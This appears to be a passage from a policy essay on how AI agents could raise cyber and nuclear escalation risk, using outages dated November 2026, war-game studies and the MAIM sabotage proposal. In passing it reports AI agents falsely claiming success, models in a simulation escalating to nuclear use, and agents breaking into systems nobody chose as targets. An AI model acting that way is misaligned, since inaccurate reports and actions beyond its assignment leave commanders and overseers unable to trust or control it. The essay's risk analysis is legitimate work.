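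An expected yearly loss also doesn't distinguish frequent small attacks from a rare enormous one. A $100 billion attack with a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year adds $100 million to the expected loss, the same as all the ransomware in the example without AI. A company can insure itself against the ransomware, but a society might struggle to recover from the enormous attack.

### When damage becomes a catastrophe

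*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late-2025 survey that asked 272 AI experts how likely 24 risks were to cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts' average estimate for "weapons & cyberattacks" was above 10%, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risk.

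This figure is weak evidence about cyberattacks because the category also includes biological and autonomous weapons. The experts may also have overestimated small probabilities. They gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with those practical steps. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be above 70%. The risks overlap, so the combined chance would be lower. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

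The threshold also combines very different outcomes. It treats $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. An attack ten times as costly as NotPetya would reach the financial threshold even if it killed nobody. Such an attack would badly hurt many companies, but $100 billion is only about 0.1% of the world's annual output. A million deaths would be far worse, and no known cyberattack has killed anywhere near that many people.

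People can usually repair the damage from a cyberattack, which is a good reason to doubt that one could cause mass death by itself. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers within ten days of NotPetya. A cyberattack that disrupts a water plant or cuts a city's power for an evening leaves the pumps, pipes and power stations in place, whereas people have to rebuild them after an earthquake or a bombing.

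This argument is strongest when an attack is small compared with the number of people who can repair the damage. Suppose a country has 50 engineers who can each restore one water system a day. They could restore 30 systems, about as many as were attacked in Minnesota, within a day, but 3,000 would take them 60 days. If AI agents broke into another 50 every day, the engineers would never catch up, and people whose systems were still down would need safe water from somewhere else.

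The argument also fails for damage that restoring computers cannot undo. Patients may die while a hospital restores its systems, and a large electrical transformer can take more than a year to replace. A state that attacked several services at once could slow each repair, since engineers need telephones, fuel and electricity. In a war, they might also have to work under bombardment.

Alarms, spare storage and staff who can run a plant by hand limit the damage whether or not the attacker uses AI. Taking water controllers off the internet, as CISA advises, would also prevent many of the simplest attacks and make it harder for an AI agent to get back into a system that an engineer has just repaired.

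## The November 2026 outages: how a misread incident could lead to war

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures disrupted Microsoft's email, American air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, Apple's online services and a classified network at the NSA. Officials and the companies found no evidence that anyone had attacked these systems or that the failures were connected. But the public waited 17 days for a detailed explanation of why flights across the United States had stopped. In a military confrontation, a government might have to decide within hours whether an enemy had caused such failures, and a wrong answer could help start a war.

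### A week of failures

| Date | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or 12 November | Microsoft 365 email and workplace tools, for nearly a day | A defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in July, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | Air traffic radar and communications; flights stopped for more than four hours | A new router flooded an old network with messages |
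| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's online banking and payments | A software bug, which an FBI official traced to an update released that day |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store, music and support services | An internal update |
| 17 November | The NSA's internal network | "Routine maintenance", according to the agency |

Most of these explanations appear in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) adds the details about Microsoft and the bank, and dates the Microsoft outage to the 12th.

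Many people suspected an attack anyway. *Conspiracy Cranks Are Having an Absolute Field Day* (Wilkins, 2026) attributes the spread of rumours of a global blackout on 17 November partly to a government test of emergency alerts scheduled for that day. Sean Wiswesser, a former CIA station chief, thought it "way too presumptuous" to rule out an attack so soon (Shalev, 2026, *It's Too Soon To Say America Wasn't Attacked*). Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said he was 98% certain that there had been no cyberattack. In the same interview, he passed on a theory from an unnamed contact in the technology industry that AI programs that write and repair code were responsible because they were overwhelming older systems.

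These suspicions were reasonable, because hackers were attacking some of the same institutions. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) mentions a separate incident involving JPMorgan Chase customers' data. Later that month, a source told the Associated Press that someone had breached an unclassified CIA system.

The government denied an attack well before it could explain the failures. Four days after the grounding, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of hostile activity in any of the incidents (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). By then the FAA, which runs air traffic control, had described a flood of data on its network but was still looking for the root cause. On 30 November its contractor, L3Harris, blamed two incompatible types of router and said a recent switch from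 copper wire to fibre had made the problem worse (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). A day later the head of the FAA blamed a badly installed router and a flaw in a fibre line (Associated Press, 2026, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*).

The two accounts overlap, but each favors the party that gave it. The contractor asked the router's manufacturer to change its software, while the FAA pointed to the installation. Investigators needed more than two weeks to learn this much, even though they were examining their own country's network with the contractor's help and no enemy was tampering with the evidence.

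### The part played by hurried patching

AI may have contributed to some of the failures indirectly, by finding so many vulnerabilities that organisations had to install patches faster than they could test them. Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 hired contractors fixing flaws that Mythos had exposed, according to *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026).

The best-supported case is the NSA's. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after the agency patched them in response to the October PHP alert. The agency's own description, "routine maintenance", is vaguer but consistent with his account.

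The evidence about the banks is mixed. Senator Mark Warner's office linked their outages to badly installed patches, and Bank of America's chief executive also blamed AI-driven security work (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). JPMorgan Chase described only a software bug. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) treated AI as the confirmed cause, but the newspaper report behind it relied on three anonymous sources, according to Crosscheck (2026, *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?*).

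The grounding of flights had no known connection to AI or security patches. The new router was part of a long-planned replacement of old equipment, and L3Harris had made similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic (Funk, 2026, *FAA leader to face Congress*). Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage but did not disclose what its July fix was for.

### From a failure to a war

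The outages came as President Trump was travelling to Shenzhen to discuss limits on nuclear weapons with the leaders of China and Russia (Boak and Price, 2026). The outages embarrassed him, but nobody was close to fighting. Suppose instead that the same failures happen while American and Chinese warships are facing each other near Taiwan. The president learns that 17 of the country's 22 regional air traffic centres have unreliable radar and radio, that a large bank cannot process payments and that an NSA network is down. Engineers have several theories about the cause but have not confirmed any of them.

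AI makes such a week more likely by increasing the number of attacks and of hurried patches. A modest increase in failures can produce many more clusters. If serious outages happen at random and average one a week, five or more will fall in the same week about once every five years. If the average doubles to two a week, this will happen between two and three times a year. Real outages are not fully independent, because many organisations install the same patch at the same time, and this makes clusters even more common. But old equipment also fails without AI, as the air traffic network did.

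The president's advisers now look for an intruder, and they may well find one. In 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese state-backed group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. If investigators found such a group in a telephone network during the crisis, few advisers would believe it was a coincidence, though the group might have nothing to do with the outages.

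AI agents add to this danger by letting spies enter more networks. They also make it harder to tell who is responsible, because neither an attack's sophistication nor its use of a shared tool such as ARTEX now points clearly to a particular state. McMillan (2026) writes in *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* that AI has made it hard to distinguish threats from the constant updates meant to stop them.

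Deception is much older than AI, though. Russian military intelligence made its cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics look like North Korea's work, but analysts eventually saw through it. Defenders can also use AI to investigate faster, as Hugging Face did. A well-placed informant in Beijing would still be as useful as before, provided the message arrived in time.

If the president provisionally blames China, military commanders have to consider whether their own communications will fail next, since armed forces send a good deal of routine traffic over commercial networks. Commanders who can reach every ship tonight may be unable to tomorrow. Before AI agents, they could assume that an enemy needed months to prepare an attack on another network. The ARTEX intrusions that took only hours make that assumption less safe. But silencing a navy is much harder than breaking into a company, because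 a navy has its own radio and satellite links. During the November outage, the NSA said its most important capabilities remained fully operational.

In the last step, both sides feel pressure to act first. If the president believes that China is about to blind American forces, an early strike on Chinese missile launchers might look like a way to save thousands of sailors. China's leaders know that they did not cause the outages, so when they see the Americans preparing to strike, they may conclude that Washington is using the outages as a pretext. That would give them their own reason to act first.

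AI could shorten this exchange if both sides rely on it to interpret events and recommend responses. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the leaders of fictional countries. All five tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Current models may behave differently, and simulated leaders face no real consequences. People still decide whether to go to war, and they can choose to wait, which is easier for a country with submarines that could retaliate even after a surprise attack.

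### Spies in nuclear systems

Misjudgement is most dangerous in nuclear command and warning systems, which are the satellites, radars, computers and communication links that detect an attack and carry an order to launch. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, so leaders may have only a few minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

A state may have good reason to spy on a rival's nuclear command, such as to learn whether the rival is preparing to attack, and the answer could be reassuring. But access that lets an intruder read messages may also let the intruder block or alter them. Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) describes this problem in computer networks generally, where an intrusion that a state considers defensive can look to its rival like preparation for attack.

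The same intrusion can also have a different purpose. James Acton pointed out in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) that some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and non-nuclear forces. If China disrupted an American early-warning satellite to protect its own non-nuclear missiles from interception, the United States might think China was preparing a nuclear strike.

In 2018 the United States said it might consider using nuclear weapons after a major non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine also allowed nuclear use if an attack on critical sites would undermine its ability to retaliate. Neither policy set out how to tell such an attack from espionage.

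Nuclear systems also fail without being attacked. In October 2010 an American base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 nuclear missiles for almost an hour because a circuit card was installed incorrectly, a mistake much like the one the FAA blamed for the grounding. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

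Hackers can create false warnings too. In early November 2026, they reportedly sent fake nuclear alerts through public emergency apps in Russia and Ukraine (Paganini, 2026, *Hackers Send Fake Nuclear Threat Alerts to Ukrainian and Russian Citizens*). Breaking into a phone app is far easier than deceiving a military radar, and militaries do not use these apps to detect missiles. However, public panic could make it harder for a leader to wait.

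AI agents could enter a nuclear network without anyone having chosen it as a target. For example, a spy service might tell an agent to collect everything it can from a rival state's defence contractors. If one contractor maintains software for early-warning radars, the agent could use stolen passwords to enter the radar system. The rival would have little reason to believe the intrusion was an accident. Nuclear systems are harder to reach than most, because many are separate from the internet and some use very old equipment. Nobody has publicly documented an AI agent inside one.

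In a war game with 580 players, described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer tested how people might react. They varied whether teams had a secret way to disable the enemy's nuclear command and whether their own command was vulnerable. Players who feared for their own systems did not rush to use nuclear weapons. The greater danger was overconfidence among players who could secretly disable the enemy's command, who planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Some of those with vulnerable systems gave subordinates advance authority to launch, or automated the response.

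The finding about overconfidence is particularly worrying when applied to AI agents, because they sometimes report success when they have failed. A commander who hears that an agent has disabled the enemy's missiles might order an attack that would otherwise seem suicidal. But actual leaders might be more cautious than the players, who were not responsible for real lives.

### Why hacking has rarely led to war

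States have broken into one another's computers for decades without going to war over it. Valeriano and Maness (2014) found in *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists* that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states used cyber operations against each other between 2001 and 2011. Most of those operations were mild, and victims usually responded with restraint.

Cyber operations have sometimes replaced force. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off an airstrike, and Cyber Command attacked Iranian military computers instead. After Iranian hackers disrupted Albanian government services in 2022, Albania's government considered asking its NATO allies for help under their mutual defence clause, but broke off diplomatic relations with Iran instead.

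Public opinion may make restraint easier. *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019) reports a survey in which Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against cyberattacks than against other attacks that did the same damage. *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (Erica and Shawn Lonergan, 2023) explains restraint in more practical terms. It argues that hacking is a poor way to raise the stakes in a crisis because attackers need a long time to gain access, cannot be sure that an operation will work and usually do limited damage.

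One exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using. The two sides were already exchanging fire, so the case is better evidence that hacking can become part of a war than that it can start one.

Some reasons for restraint are weaker when AI agents carry out the attacks. If agents can gain access in hours, a state no longer has to prepare its attack long before a crisis. If they can work on hundreds of networks at once, many small disruptions could add up to a large one. Secrecy has also helped governments avoid escalation, because a leader can ignore an intrusion that the public never hears about. But agents are often noisy, and an outage that stops flights is impossible to hide. Within days of the November failures, some people close to Trump were complaining that the response had been "halting", according to a Wall Street Journal report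 quoted in Political Wire's *Cascade of Outages Triggers Conspiracy Theories* (2026). That pressure would be far stronger if they believed China was responsible.

Other reasons for restraint do not depend on speed. A leader who would rather hack than bomb can still do so, and repairable damage is still easier to forgive than deaths. The evidence therefore suggests that restraint will continue when people make the decisions and have time to think. It is much less reassuring about defensive agents that may strike back automatically, because no rival states are known to have fought that way.

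The record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose researchers had studied 400 cyber incidents and none had led to war. At 95% confidence, the true risk per incident could still be as high as about 0.75%. The risk from ordinary espionage is surely far lower, but a handful of incidents during nuclear crises could be much more dangerous than the rest, and an average across all 400 would not show this.

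### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

One prominent proposal is to use sabotage to prevent conflict. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang made it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would alarm its rivals. The state might dominate them if it succeeded, or harm everyone if it lost control of the system. Its rivals would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project.

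Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin with espionage, then might secretly sabotage a model's training. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the centre itself. Each state would know that a rush for dominance would provoke sabotage, so none would attempt one. The proposal does not require much trust, and data centres are easier to damage than hidden missiles.

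The nuclear comparison is weakest where a state has to decide when to act. A missile launch is obvious, but AI companies hand their research over to AI gradually. One government might see fully automated AI research as the point when it must strike, while another sees it as an ordinary productivity gain. The proposal's supporters can answer that rivals could agree on a limit in advance, but the rivals would need a definition that still worked after the methods changed.

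Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may not see how close a rival is to superintelligence. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its computers are answering customers' questions or training a dangerous model. A state might miss a real breakthrough, or attack a rival because of a false report. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest more transparency, and inspections that use AI tools to reveal as little commercial information as possible. Spies could also help, although a project that fears sabotage will try harder to keep them out.

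Sabotage could also escalate. The MAIM proposal recommends that states explain in advance which actions they would take, and place data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. But companies use the same data centres for banking, hospitals and sometimes military work, so destroying one might look like the start of a war. A power failure at an American AI company during tense negotiations would be as ambiguous as the November outages, and under MAIM the United States would have an official reason to suspect China.

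Deterrence would probably work best against a large, visible project that needs many months in one place. It would work less well against a breakthrough that needs little extra computing power, or against stolen model weights that a state could run on machines its rivals had never identified. MAIM also does not directly address AI agents already in use.

### The rules that exist and those still on paper

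| Rule or proposal | Status | What it would require of states |
|---|---|---|
| UN norms on state conduct | Voluntary; all UN members have endorsed them | Not to damage another country's critical infrastructure intentionally, or knowingly let others use their territory for harmful cyber activity |
| Law of armed conflict | Binding during armed conflict | To attack only military targets, take precautions and avoid excessive civilian harm |
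| Paris Call, November 2026 | Political commitment by six countries and ten companies | To support outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious AI incidents |
| Manchester Compact | Planned by Britain for 2027 | Possibly to keep AI under human control, disclose risks and incidents, and allow independent checks |

One of the 11 UN norms from 2015 is that states should consider all relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of attribution, before responding. A government should do this after an unexplained outage, but the norm sets no standard of proof. Governments can use a UN directory of official contacts, which opened in 2024, to ask one another about an incident. The norms do not forbid ordinary espionage, and a state can secretly prepare to attack a power grid without yet damaging it.

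The law of armed conflict is stricter, and a state remains responsible for its armed forces when they use AI agents. A commander who launches an agent against an air defence network would still have to consider whether the agent might disable a hospital. The law is less clear about civilians who launch agents on their own initiative because, as Saito and colleagues point out, civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. If a volunteer spends ten minutes setting up agents that attack for a month, it is unclear whether the enemy may target the volunteer during those ten minutes, for the whole month or not at all.

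Older weapons such as mines also act after the person who placed them has left. Saito and colleagues think AI agents differ in how much the person decided in advance. A mine carries out a fixed design, while an agent may choose its own route and targets. They recommend measuring how specific the person's instructions were, but found that existing AI governance tools do not record this. Such records could help a government show after an accident that it had not ordered an agent to attack a particular system.

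The Paris Call's incident alerts could help governments recognise a runaway agent before they mistake it for an attack. But its signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China joined, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The alerts would therefore be of limited use in a crisis between those two countries.

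Britain hopes to bring in more countries through its presidency of the G20, a group that includes the United States, China and Russia. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out the plan on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Governments have yet to negotiate the text, so it might bind them to very little. A commitment to human control would also need to specify which decisions it covers. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement does not stop an AI agent from entering the systems that inform that decision.

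A narrower promise might do more to prevent a nuclear mistake. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, proposed in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014) that the major powers agree not to break into one another's nuclear command systems. States could not fully verify compliance, and an intruder they discovered might belong to a third country. But they would not need to inspect every AI agent, because each state could search its own systems for intruders. States would also lose some valuable intelligence, including information that might reassure them in a crisis.
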